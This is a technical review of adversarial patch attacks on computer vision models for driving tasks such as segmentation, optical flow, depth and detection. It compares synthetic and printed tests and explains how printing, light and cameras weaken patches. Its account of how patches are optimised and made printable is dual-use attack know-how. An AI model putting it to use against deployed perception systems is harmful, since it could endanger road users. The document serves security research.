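# Testing adversarial patches on synthetic images and in print: why success rates fall in the physical world

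## What adversarial patches are and how they are tested

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, often a small disc or square in garish colours, with pixels optimised to make a computer vision model err when the pattern is in view. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. The patch does not have to cover the object it interferes with or resemble anything. Engineers worry about patches because anyone with a colour printer can make one and put it on a wall or road sign, without access to the computer that runs the model.

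The adversarial patch in its present form dates from 2017, when Brown, Mané and colleagues published *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain sight. Other researchers had already printed eyeglass frames that caused errors in face recognition, but those frames suited one wearer and one orientation. The toaster sticker was a universal patch, a single pattern intended to work on many images, whatever else they contain.

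### Patches and whole-image noise

Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image by a little. If $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ a layer of noise of the same size, the attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$, with a cap on $\delta$ so that a person sees no difference. For a patch, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give a different expression, which in slightly altered letters reads

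$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the patch area, the image is unchanged. Inside it, the patch replaces the original pixels, although some attacks add the patch's values to them instead.

Whole-image noise has no obvious physical counterpart. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on stop signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They point out that an attacker cannot repaint the background behind a sign, which also changes as the camera moves, and that a camera may not register such faint noise. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise computed for one image also loses its effect on pictures of the same scene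 from another angle or in other light. Attackers may also have little motive to use such noise. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) observe that anyone able to edit the pixels inside a car's computer has already broken into the system and could do more damage by simpler means.

A patch avoids these difficulties but has to be large and visible. Brown and colleagues compare it with changing a single pixel, which is enough to make a classifier mislabel most 32-by-32 images if the attacker can tailor the change to each image and accepts any wrong label. A pattern that must produce one chosen label, on any image and at any position, needs far more area.

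### What the attacked models produce

A classifier produces one label per image, so its errors are easy to recognise. Most of the models in this report produce more complex outputs, and what counts as an error differs between them.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. The model scores every class at each pixel and picks the one with the highest score. An error is a region with the wrong class, such as a stretch of road labelled as pavement or a pedestrian labelled as road. Brown and colleagues expected that a toaster patch in front of a segmentation model would be labelled as a toaster and leave the labels in the rest of the image unchanged. Later attacks try to change those other labels. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, leave the patch's own pixels out of the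 quantity they optimise, so that only errors elsewhere in the image count. Rossolini and colleagues found that the damage often stays in the area around the patch, which partly supports what Brown and colleagues expected.

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two consecutive frames of a video. Each pixel's motion is an arrow, given by a pair of numbers $(u, v)$ for its horizontal and vertical displacement. The usual measure of error is the end-point error, the distance in pixels between the tips of the predicted and true arrows. In one example from *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019), a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the flow over about half of it, although two other methods were barely affected on the same frames. True motion is hard to obtain for real video, so Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches against the network's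 own output on clean frames and kept the small annotated set for scoring.

Monocular depth estimation models predict a distance for every pixel in a single image. The image alone does not determine these distances, because a small object nearby can look identical to a large one far away, so the models rely on patterns learned in training. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, the first patch attack on such models, by Yamanaka and colleagues in 2020, was designed to make the model assign the area covered by the patch a depth chosen by the attacker. For a car that steers by camera, the dangerous error is presumably judging a nearby obstacle to be far away.

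Object detection is the most familiar of the four. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector's output as a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. Software then normally discards boxes that score below a threshold. A patch can therefore leave an object without a box, put it in the wrong category, or produce a box where there is nothing. Patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the many candidate regions a detector examines, which prevent one conspicuous item from determining the output.

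### How a patch is computed

Whatever the task, the computation has much the same form. The attacker looks for the patch that does the most harm on average, over many images and many ways of seeing the patch:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ t \sim T,\ l \sim L}\Big[\, J\big(f(A(p, x, l, t)),\ y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn from a collection $X$, $t$ is a transformation drawn from a set $T$ (for instance a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or added noise), and $l$ is a position drawn from the permitted positions $L$. The operator $A$ applies the transformation to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into the image at that position. The victim model is $f$, and $y$ is the correct output for the image, such as a map of classes or a field of arrows. The loss $J$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the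 average over all the random draws, and $\arg\max$ picks out the patch $p^{*}$ with the highest average loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead maximises the logarithm of that answer's probability, which is how Brown and colleagues obtained their toaster patch.

A computer starts with an initial pattern and draws a batch of images and transformations. It works out which small change to each patch pixel would raise the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with a new batch.

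Averaging over transformations in this way is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) because earlier adversarial images stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Two patches made with EOT may have been prepared very differently, because the range of transformations varies between papers. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. Ranjan and colleagues, working on optical flow, allowed rotations of up to 10 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. Wang and colleagues describe rotations of up to 15 degrees and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original as widely used.

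These ranges matter when interpreting a result because, as Athalye and colleagues state, the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. Within it, the classifier gave their flat adversarial images the intended wrong label 96.4% of the time on average, across 1,000 random transformations of each of 1,000 images. But those transformations came from the same distribution as the ones used in the optimisation. The physical world has its own distribution, which nobody can write down, so the attacker has to work with a substitute.

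Simulation is a better substitute for physical testing with some objects than with others. Athalye and colleagues also used the same procedure to optimise colourings for whole three-dimensional objects rather than patches. In simulation, the intended wrong label appeared in 83.4% of views, averaged over 200 colourings. They then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59%. The comparison is loose, since two objects are a small sample and the photographer simply walked around them. Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects, so they included photographs of real signs at different distances and angles in their own optimisation. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

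### The kinds of test

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself. Tests of patches differ in which of these steps the tester carries out and which the tester imitates in software. In a physical test, somebody prints the patch, places it and photographs it, while in a synthetic test the patch exists only in digital form.

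The simplest synthetic test is the overlay test, in which software pastes the patch into an existing image. Brown and colleagues measured their success rates this way. For every patch size, they inserted each patch at random positions in 400 random photographs, and they used a picture of an actual toaster for comparison. The photographs and the victim model are real, but the tester assumes that the patch's colours reach the model as computed, that the patch is as sharp as the file, that no shadow falls across it, and that there would be a surface at that spot to hold it. Software can imitate some of these effects, but only those the tester thought of. Wang and colleagues add that digital attacks are optimised and evaluated under the same conditions, which makes a high score less surprising than it looks. Overlay tests on optical flow also make an assumption about movement. Ranjan and colleagues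 at first pasted their patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were a sticker on the windscreen rather than a poster that the car drives past.

In a simulator test, the patch is a texture on a surface in a rendered three-dimensional scene. Studies of driving often use CARLA, a simulator that supplies towns, traffic and weather. The simulator calculates perspective from the scene's geometry, so a patch on a virtual billboard shrinks with distance and slants as the car passes. Researchers can also repeat the same drive as often as they need. However, the behaviour of light, materials and the lens is still assumed, and the towns are fictional. Nesti and colleagues explicitly left the question of whether CARLA results carry over to real roads for future work.

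The terms "physical" and "real-world" don't always mean that a patch was printed and filmed or photographed, so readers have to check how each test was done. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), which disguises patches as manhole covers to attack depth and segmentation models, bases its claim of effectiveness on "physical simulations", which are tests in a simulator. Nesti and colleagues use "real-world adversarial examples" for patches designed to remain effective after printing, including those they tested only in software.

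Testers can still control the conditions after printing a patch. Eykholt and colleagues photographed their altered stop signs from 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre, and counted a success only if the model had classified the clean sign correctly from the same position. Such a test uses real ink, paper, lens and sensor, but it assumes that the chosen positions and lighting represent the ones that matter. Eykholt and colleagues fixed the positions but not the light, and they cropped each sign out of its photograph by hand before classification. When the crop was partly random, the rate at which one sticker design produced the intended label fell from 100% to an average of 70%. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical evaluations are often unsystematic and rely on isolated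 successes instead of measurement. It proposes a laboratory with controlled lighting and life-sized cardboard cut-outs as targets. Its patches appear on a digital screen, which makes them easy to swap but again leaves printing out of the test.

The last kind of test puts the printed patch into a scene the tester does not control. Eykholt and colleagues drove towards their signs at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone filming from the car. Nesti and colleagues set up a printed billboard outdoors. Everything in the image is now real, but each recording is made on one street, with one camera, in one afternoon's light. When the patch fails, it is hard to tell why. The tester still assumes that other streets and days would give similar results.

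Success often drops at each step towards realism, but not always. Nesti and colleagues call their attacks "notably less effective in the real world". Brown and colleagues found that their printed patch affected a third-party phone app only when it filled much of the picture, and suggested that they had not optimised it for printing. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches against detectors kept their effect through printing, photography and placement in real scenes. The drive-by tests of Eykholt and colleagues had mixed results. Against one classifier, success fell from 100% in the stationary test to 84.8% of video frames, and against another it rose from 80% to 87.5%. The rise may mean little, because the stationary test used 15 positions and a different result at just one would change the success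 rate by almost seven points.

A single average can also hide disagreement between two kinds of test. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, photographed them from many positions, and computed overlays for the same camera positions. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model fails as the attacker intends, was 45.26% in the photographs and 51.72% in the overlays. But at distances under a metre and angles of 45 degrees or more, it was 0.19% in the photographs and 59.85% in the overlays. At the same angles but between one and three metres, the printed patches succeeded more often than the overlays, at 66.89% against 55.60%. No fixed correction can therefore turn a synthetic result into a physical one, and for each task and each step we need to ask what a success rate from one kind of test lets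 us infer about the next.

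## Why attacks on segmentation, optical flow and depth are mostly tested on synthetic images

In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026), You, Jiang and colleagues complain that most studies evaluate adversarial attacks digitally. For their own study, they fixed infrared lights to a plastic plate and moved it along a track in front of a camera. Researchers have printed patches for segmentation, optical flow and depth estimation, so for these tasks the complaint is fairer about how attacks are measured than about whether they are demonstrated physically. In two of the earliest cases, almost all the published scores come from digital tests.

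Ranjan and colleagues filmed a printed patch in a scene with the camera both still and moving, and described how two optical flow networks reacted. They measured end-point errors only on edited frames from KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car. Nesti and colleagues printed a poster to attack segmentation and called the results preliminary. They reported tables of scores only for the CARLA simulator and Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street photographs. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues put printed patterns into real scenes to attack depth estimation (*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, 2020).

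Later work includes both digital and physical tests. On segmentation, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* and *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) both used Cityscapes and printed nothing. On optical flow, *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) pasted patches into five datasets to test whether two defences work. Depth has seen more physical testing. *DepthVanish* (2025) tried its patches as objects in front of stereo systems, which infer depth from two cameras, and *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) projected patterns of light onto real objects. The table also includes an older segmentation attack from *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*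 (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) because it is a clear example of an additive patch.

| Attack | Task | Additive or replacement | Test images | Printed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka and Salzmann (2019) | Segmentation | Additive | Edited images | No |
| Nesti and colleagues (2022) | Segmentation | Replacement | Cityscapes, CARLA, own street photographs | Yes, a 1 m × 2 m poster |
| *Cross-Model Transferability* (2025) | Segmentation | Replacement | Cityscapes | No |
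| Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) | Segmentation | Replacement (implied) | Cityscapes | No |
| Ranjan and colleagues (2019) | Optical flow | Replacement | KITTI, own video | Yes |
| Scheurer and colleagues (2023) | Optical flow | Replacement | KITTI and four other datasets | No |
| You and colleagues (2026) | Optical flow | Added light | Own video of a moving plate | No, infrared lights |
| Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) | Depth, one camera | Replacement | Real scenes | Yes |
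| *DepthVanish* (2025) | Depth, two cameras | Replacement (implied) | Digital images and real scenes | Yes |
| Kusakabe and colleagues (2025) | Depth, one camera | Added light | Real objects | No, projector |

Researchers printed four of the eight patches in the table, so it would be too strong to say that most of these attacks were tested only on synthetic images. The table is a selection and probably understates the physical work on depth. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites three other depth attacks with "physical" in their titles, though the word alone does not prove that anyone printed a patch. *SAAM* (2023) says its depth patch "can be easily printed", and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) assumes an attacker who places a printable patch by the road. Both statements describe what an attacker could do and do not establish that researchers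 tested a printed patch.

### What the formula assumes about the surface

Part of the explanation lies in how researchers write down the attack. The formula of Sharma and colleagues describes a replacement patch. With $d$ for the values that the attacker computes, it reads

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot d$$

An additive patch instead gives

$$x' = x + m \odot d$$

so that the patch area shows $x + d$, the old content plus a change, and not $d$ alone. An opaque sticker behaves like the replacement formula. The additive formula describes somebody who can alter pixels after the camera has captured them. To get the same image with paper, the attacker would have to print a picture of the background with the change already included, and then mount it in exact alignment with the real background.

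Even a perfectly aligned print matches the additive formula under only one lighting condition. Suppose a matte wall reflects 40% of the light falling on it and the camera records this as 0.40, on a scale where brightness is proportional to light. To add 0.30, the attacker prints a sheet that reflects 70%. In the original light, the camera records the sheet as 0.70, which matches the formula's 0.40 + 0.30. If a cloud then halves the light, the wall's brightness drops to 0.20, and the formula gives 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. But the sheet's brightness also halves, to 0.35.

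In general, if the wall has reflectance $w$ and the light changes by a factor $E$, the gap between the formula and the print is

$$(Ew + d) - E(w + d) = (1 - E)\,d$$

At half light the formula is therefore wrong by half of the intended change. A camera that doubles its exposure in response would bring the wall back to 0.40 and the sheet to 0.70, so an even layer of cloud may do little harm. A shadow that covers the wall but not the rest of the street gets no such correction. (Image files usually store brightness on a curve, which alters these figures but does not remove the disagreement.)

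Software can fix the problem by dimming the patch together with the wall. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patches on road signs, turns each patch $P$ into $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ adjusts contrast and $\beta$ adjusts brightness. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, the sheet's 0.70 becomes 0.35, as it should.

Replacement patches need this adjustment too. If software darkens the street to half its brightness and then pastes the patch at an unchanged 0.70, the error is 0.35, more than twice the additive formula's 0.15. A similar mismatch affects size in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. During optimisation, the software rescales each street photograph by a factor between 0.5 and 2, crops it, sometimes flips it, and then pastes an unaltered patch of 200 by 200 pixels at the centre.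 The paper's reasoning is that a patch should work in its standard form however the camera sees the street. But in a camera's image, a real poster shrinks, tilts and darkens along with the street around it. The replacement formula accounts only for the opacity of paper, so the tester has to apply these other changes to the patch separately.

Alignment is a harder problem than light for additive patches, especially faint ones. For example, an attacker may want to add 0.05 to a brick wall with bricks at 0.40 and mortar at 0.60. If the print sits one pixel to the side, some pixels that should show mortar plus the change (0.65) show brick plus the change (0.45). Those pixels are then 0.15 darker than the clean wall instead of 0.05 brighter. Nakka and Salzmann's attack belongs in this category because its noise is too faint for people to notice. Each print also suits only one wall, so a universal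 additive patch would need a new print for every background. Over a wall at 0.80, a change of 0.30 would require a sheet that reflects 110% of the light it receives.

The word "additive" does not reliably show which formula an attack uses. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, call their patch additive but give the replacement formula. Nesti and colleagues also describe adding the patch to the image, but their function replaces an area of it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe placing a patch and compare it with an earlier replacement patch, so the table lists theirs as a replacement by implication.

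### Films and projectors

A transparent film offers a partial way round, since it changes a view without hiding it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) models this as a blend,

$$x' = (1 - \alpha) \odot x + \alpha \odot \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the film's colour and $\alpha$ its opacity at each pixel. The attacker sticks small opaque dots over the camera lens. Because of the lens's optics, each dot appears in the image as a translucent blotch that is strongest in the middle and fades outwards. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) applies the same kind of blend to a printed film on the lens of a camera that feeds an object detector. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), the computer optimises the opacity mask along with the pattern, which allows a larger patch without making it more conspicuous.

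The blend still differs from addition because it can be written as $x' = x + \alpha \odot (\gamma - x)$, so the change depends on what lies behind the film. White at 30% opacity raises a wall's pixel value from 0.40 to 0.58, but from 0.80 only to 0.86. An attacker also needs access to the victim's camera to put a film on the lens, and the film stays at one place in the image while the street moves past. *Adversarial camera stickers* notes that the blend is a good approximation only in sufficient light. Those three attacks target classifiers and detectors. For optical flow, Scheurer and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Benjamin Wortman that uses transparency.

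Projected light is the closest physical match to the additive formula. In the example above, a projector aimed at the wall could supply the extra 0.30. If a cloud then halves the daylight but not the beam, the camera records 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, as the formula predicts. However, a projector can only brighten the wall, and the change it makes doubles if the wall reflects twice as much light. Wang and colleagues say that such optical attacks are also sensitive to the surrounding light.

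Another advantage of lights is that researchers can test candidate patterns on the real object during optimisation, without printing each one. Kusakabe and colleagues did this, as did You and colleagues, who used nine infrared lights with individually adjustable intensities.

The formula explains why faint additive noise has not been tested in print. This matters most for segmentation, where Aggarwal and colleagues find that most attacks alter the whole image. The formula does not explain the overlay tests of 2023, 2025 and 2026 in the table, because those patches replace part of the image and could have been printed unchanged.

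### The correct answer for a new photograph

To score a prediction, a tester needs the correct output, which for these three tasks is an entire map. In the Cityscapes dataset, each photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, sorted into 19 classes. A tester who pastes a patch into one of the 500 validation photographs can use the existing labels for everything outside the patch, but one who photographs a poster on a new street has no labels. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for making neural networks safer, describes labelled data as often very costly and slow to obtain. The survey is discussing training data, but labelling test data takes the same kind of work.

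Object detection needs much less labelling. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested an A4 print fixed to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from an approaching car. The correct answer in every frame is that a person is present, so nobody needs to outline the kerb, the trees and the parked cars to check whether the detector has found the pedestrian.

Simulators solve the labelling problem because the software that draws a scene can also output the class of every pixel. Nesti and colleagues collected 350 labelled CARLA images for each of three billboards without labelling any by hand. But models trained on real streets did poorly on rendered ones, so the team first had to retrain the victim models on 600 images from the simulator. The models they attacked there were therefore somewhat different from those an attacker would meet on the road. Even after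 retraining, the models were not equally good on real and simulated images. BiSeNet, for example, scored 0.69 on clean Cityscapes images and 0.47 on clean CARLA images in mean intersection over union (mIoU), a measure from 0 to 1 of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Some of that gap comes from the measure itself, since a rare class with only a few pixels can score zero and pull down the average.

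Optical flow labels are scarce even in datasets, because a person can mark the road in a photograph but can't judge by eye how far each pixel moved between two frames. Ranjan and colleagues found no dataset of natural images with true motion at every pixel. Most flow datasets are synthetic, and KITTI gives true motion for only some of the pixels in 200 pairs of training frames. By optimising against the network's own predictions on clean frames, Ranjan and colleagues could use about 32,000 frames instead. KITTI also includes measurements of camera motion and distances in the scene, which newly filmed street footage lacks. They used these measurements to work out where to overlay a patch in the second frame so that it appeared fixed to a static object.

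The correct flow in the patch area is also unclear. Scheurer and colleagues describe two views. If the patch is part of the image, the correct motion is the patch's own, which is zero for a patch pasted at the same place in both frames. If the patch is part of the attack, the correct motion is that of the scene it covers, and a good defence should restore that motion. They avoid choosing between these views by measuring the average distance between the network's predictions with and without the patch only at pixels outside it.

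Testers can compute that measure without a dataset that supplies the true motion, but it has two weaknesses. First, it measures how much the prediction changes, not how wrong it is. Scheurer and colleagues saw this with a defence that blacks out areas of sharp contrast, because patches tend to have them. The defence also blacked out ordinary detail throughout unattacked frames, which made the flow there less accurate. When a patch had very strong contrast, the defence concentrated on the patch, and the flow improved in large parts of the image. The measure counted this improvement as damage because the prediction had changed.

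The measure's other weakness, which matters more for printed patches, is that it compares two versions of a scene that differ only in the patch. Software can produce such a pair instantly, but on a real street, cars move and the light shifts between the recording with the poster and the one without it, so the network's output would differ even if the poster did nothing. A tester can reduce this problem by using a blank or random print of the same size for comparison and filming both in quick succession, but the traffic will still differ between the recordings.

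In some physical tests, the correct answer takes almost no work to obtain. If neither the camera nor anything in front of it moves, the true optical flow is zero everywhere, and any motion the network predicts is an error. Ranjan and colleagues apply this idea in software by pasting the patch onto random noise and giving the network the same image twice. Filming a printed patch in an empty room with a camera on a tripod would work nearly as well, apart from the camera's noise. However, a still scene can't be used to test whether a patch makes a moving car appear stationary.

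Depth has a similar shortcut, because the distance to one flat object can be measured with a tape measure, while a complete depth map of a street normally requires a laser scanner or a comparable instrument. Yamanaka and colleagues designed their patches to cause errors only in the surrounding area, so a few known distances could be enough to judge them. This may be one reason researchers have tested depth attacks physically more often than segmentation attacks, although none of them says so.

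### Posters, traffic and weather

Nesti and colleagues give the most concrete account of the difficulties of testing outdoors. They needed a street corner where the victim model was already accurate, because a patch cannot spoil a prediction that is poor without it. The corner also had to be free of moving vehicles, which could have been dangerous. They had to print the patch at the highest possible resolution on a large rigid surface, which is expensive. The weather also changed during the day, which could change the results.

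Printing costs affect what a test can show. In CARLA, the researchers' billboard patch measured 3.75 m by 7.5 m. The printed poster measured 1 m by 2 m, about one fourteenth of the area, and would have to be 3.75 times closer to the camera to fill as much of the picture. A weaker effect on the street could therefore come from the poster's size as well as from ink, light or lens. The researchers also left out of the outdoor test their most precise attack, which they had fitted to the geometry of one place. It requires the exact positions of the surface and the camera for each image, which CARLA supplies but someone would have to measure on a real street.

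Safety limits how often a physical test can be repeated. In the detection test with the A4 print, the car kept driving until it reached the person wearing the patch. A research team can do this carefully a few times, but not several hundred times at different speeds and in different weather. The researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly control the conditions. They recorded competing patches with the same set-up, which makes their comparison more informative than a single demonstration, although conditions still varied between drives.

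Comparing results between papers is even harder. Hingun and colleagues point out that testers photograph their patches from different angles and distances, in different light, and sometimes use different printers. A higher success rate in one paper may therefore not mean a better patch. Hingun and colleagues also consider most physical tests too small to support statistical conclusions. To check how realistic their own software was, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a patch, while their benchmark covers 14,651 signs.

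An indoor set-up removes the traffic and the weather. You et al. controlled the lighting and their target's movement, and could stop the target on the track for as long as the optimisation needed, but their scene contained a plastic plate instead of a car or a person. They justify this by saying that a flow network responds to the movement of pixels and not to the shape or colour of objects. That is plausible for a plate against a plain background, but it does not show how the lights would perform in a busy street.

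### What synthetic tests do better

Some questions are practically out of reach without overlay or simulator tests. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* examines whether a patch made for one segmentation model also fools others. It tests eight patches, one made for each of seven models and a random-noise control, on all seven models with the 500 Cityscapes validation images. This required 4,000 edited photographs and 28,000 predictions. Doing the same with printed patches would mean mounting eight posters in turn at 500 places, with nothing else in the scene changing in between.

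Attacks that work by trial and error need even more images. *BadPart* (2024) attacks depth and flow models without knowledge of their internals, by submitting images and observing the outputs. It used 50,000 queries against a Google service that estimates depth in portraits. If each query required printing and photographing a patch, at one minute per query, the attack would take almost five weeks without a break.

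Software also lets a tester change one thing at a time. The seven-model study uses a random patch as a control. It covers the same pixels in the same photographs as the optimised patch, so any further loss of accuracy with the optimised patch must come from its pattern. Hingun and colleagues can switch their lighting adjustment on or off while keeping the sign, the camera and the patch the same. Outdoors, a change in the light usually also changes the shadows and the camera exposure.

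Shared datasets make results easier to compare across papers, but differences in image size can still get in the way. Aggarwal and colleagues could compare their patch directly with one from the seven-model study because both used Cityscapes. But they lacked the computing resources to run the SegFormer model on full-sized images. On smaller images, its mIoU under a random patch was 0.74, compared with 0.81 in the earlier study, and they left the SegFormer comparison out.

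Synthetic tests are well suited to ranking patches or models under identical conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that a patch would work on a road. Hingun and colleagues found that success in simple overlays poorly predicted success even in more realistic ones. Aggarwal and colleagues call their attack "conceptually deployable" but concede that conclusive proof would require physical experiments.

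## What printing, light and the camera do to a patch

A patch file stores colours as numbers, and an overlay test passes them to the victim model with few changes. When the patch is printed, the printer, the light and the camera each change those numbers before the model receives them.

### One colour from file to sensor

Suppose the optimisation has settled on turquoise for part of a patch. On a scale from 0 to 1, with values proportional to light, the file requests 0.00 of red, 0.80 of green and 0.60 of blue. The printer's inks can't produce such a pure turquoise, and the printed sheet reflects 20% of the red light, 60% of the green and 50% of the blue. (The figures in this example are made up, but the kinds of change are real.)

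The colour of the light also changes how the printed patch looks. Compared with a white lamp, a warm one might give off as much red, 80% as much green and half as much blue. A printed colour with red, green and blue values of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50 would then become 0.20, 0.48 and 0.25, a dull green. Glossy paper also mirrors some of the lamp's light, which washes out all the colours.

The camera then scales all three values by its exposure. If it doubles them, they become 0.40, 0.96 and 0.50. White balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light, multiplies each value separately so that white paper looks white. For this lamp, the right factors are 1, 1.25 and 2, giving 0.40, 1.20 and 1.00. The image file cannot store 1.20, so the camera cuts it off at 1.00, which is called clipping. The turquoise has become a pale cyan, and its green and blue values, which differed in the patch's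 original file, are now the same. Where two neighbouring areas of a patch both clip, the pattern between them disappears.

Noise also changes each pixel's value slightly at random, and compression discards some fine detail. *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on software that rates video quality, mentions that compression also affects how well a patch works after capture.

Some of these changes can cancel out. Without the doubled exposure, white balance would have removed the lamp's colour completely and restored the printed sheet's values of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50. These would still differ from the values in the file, because a camera setting that applies equally to the whole picture cannot undo the printer's errors.

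### Gamut and colour difference

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, which depends on the inks and the paper. Colour-management software replaces any colour outside the gamut with one on its boundary. Print shops describe each combination of printer and paper in a file called a profile. El Asaleh, Filicetti and Sharma (2016), in *Evaluation and use of gamut information in ICC output profiles*, describe information about in-gamut colours as critical for people who create printed content. An optimisation that searches all red, green and blue values does not use this information.

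RGB values are a poor basis for measuring how far a printed colour is from the requested one, because equal steps in RGB don't look equally large. Colour scientists therefore use the CIELAB system, which describes a colour by its lightness $L^*$, its position $a^*$ between green and red, and its position $b^*$ between blue and yellow. The distance from grey is the chroma,

$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$$

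and the direction from grey is the hue. The colour difference measure CIEDE2000 combines the differences in lightness, chroma and hue:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

The primes mark slightly adjusted CIELAB values. The three $S$ terms reduce the weight of a difference where the eye is less sensitive to it, and $R_T$ is a correction mainly for blues. A value of about 1 is the smallest difference a person can see between two samples side by side, and 10 is obvious at a glance. Colour scientists fitted the formula to human judgements of small differences, so 20 does not mean exactly twice as different as 10. A neural network may also not be sensitive to the same differences as the human eye.

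### The non-printability score and total variation

Many attacks deal with printing by adding a penalty, the non-printability score or NPS, to the quantity that the computer minimises. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used it for a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that hides a person from a detector. They define it as

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P}\ \min_{c \in C}\ |p - c|$$

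For each pixel colour $p$ in the patch $P$, the computer finds the distance to the nearest colour $c$ in a list $C$ of printable colours, then adds up these distances. The sum is zero if the patch is made entirely of colours from the list.

Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* adds up the absolute differences in red, green and blue, while *APARATE* (2023), another attack on depth estimation, uses the straight-line distance. Wei and colleagues give the squared distance in their survey, and *Ti-Patch* multiplies the distances to all the colours in the list. If the list has two colours, at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from a pixel, the nearest distance is 0.3, its square is 0.09 and the product is 0.15. If it has 30 colours, all 0.5 away, the nearest distance is 0.5 but the product is about one billionth. *Robustness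 Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also divides the total by the number of pixels. Readers therefore need to check both the formula and the list before comparing scores between papers.

The list of printable colours is usually the weaker part. Thys and colleagues define the score for "a common printer" and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) for "a normal printer", although every printer and paper has its own gamut. *APARATE* takes its printable colours from earlier work. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the score to a patch for T-shirts, and cloth takes ink differently from paper. The researchers who introduced the score, for printed eyeglass frames, photographed a palette from their own printer. When others reuse such a list with different equipment, a low score means only that a different printer could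 produce similar colours.

Even an accurate list contains only the colours the printer produces, not the values a file needs to produce them. In the turquoise example, a green value of 0.80 in the file printed as 0.60. The list would therefore include a green of 0.60, but a file with that value would probably print duller still. The score is also only a penalty, so the patch can still include some unprintable colours if they strengthen the attack enough. The formula also doesn't account for the light or the camera.

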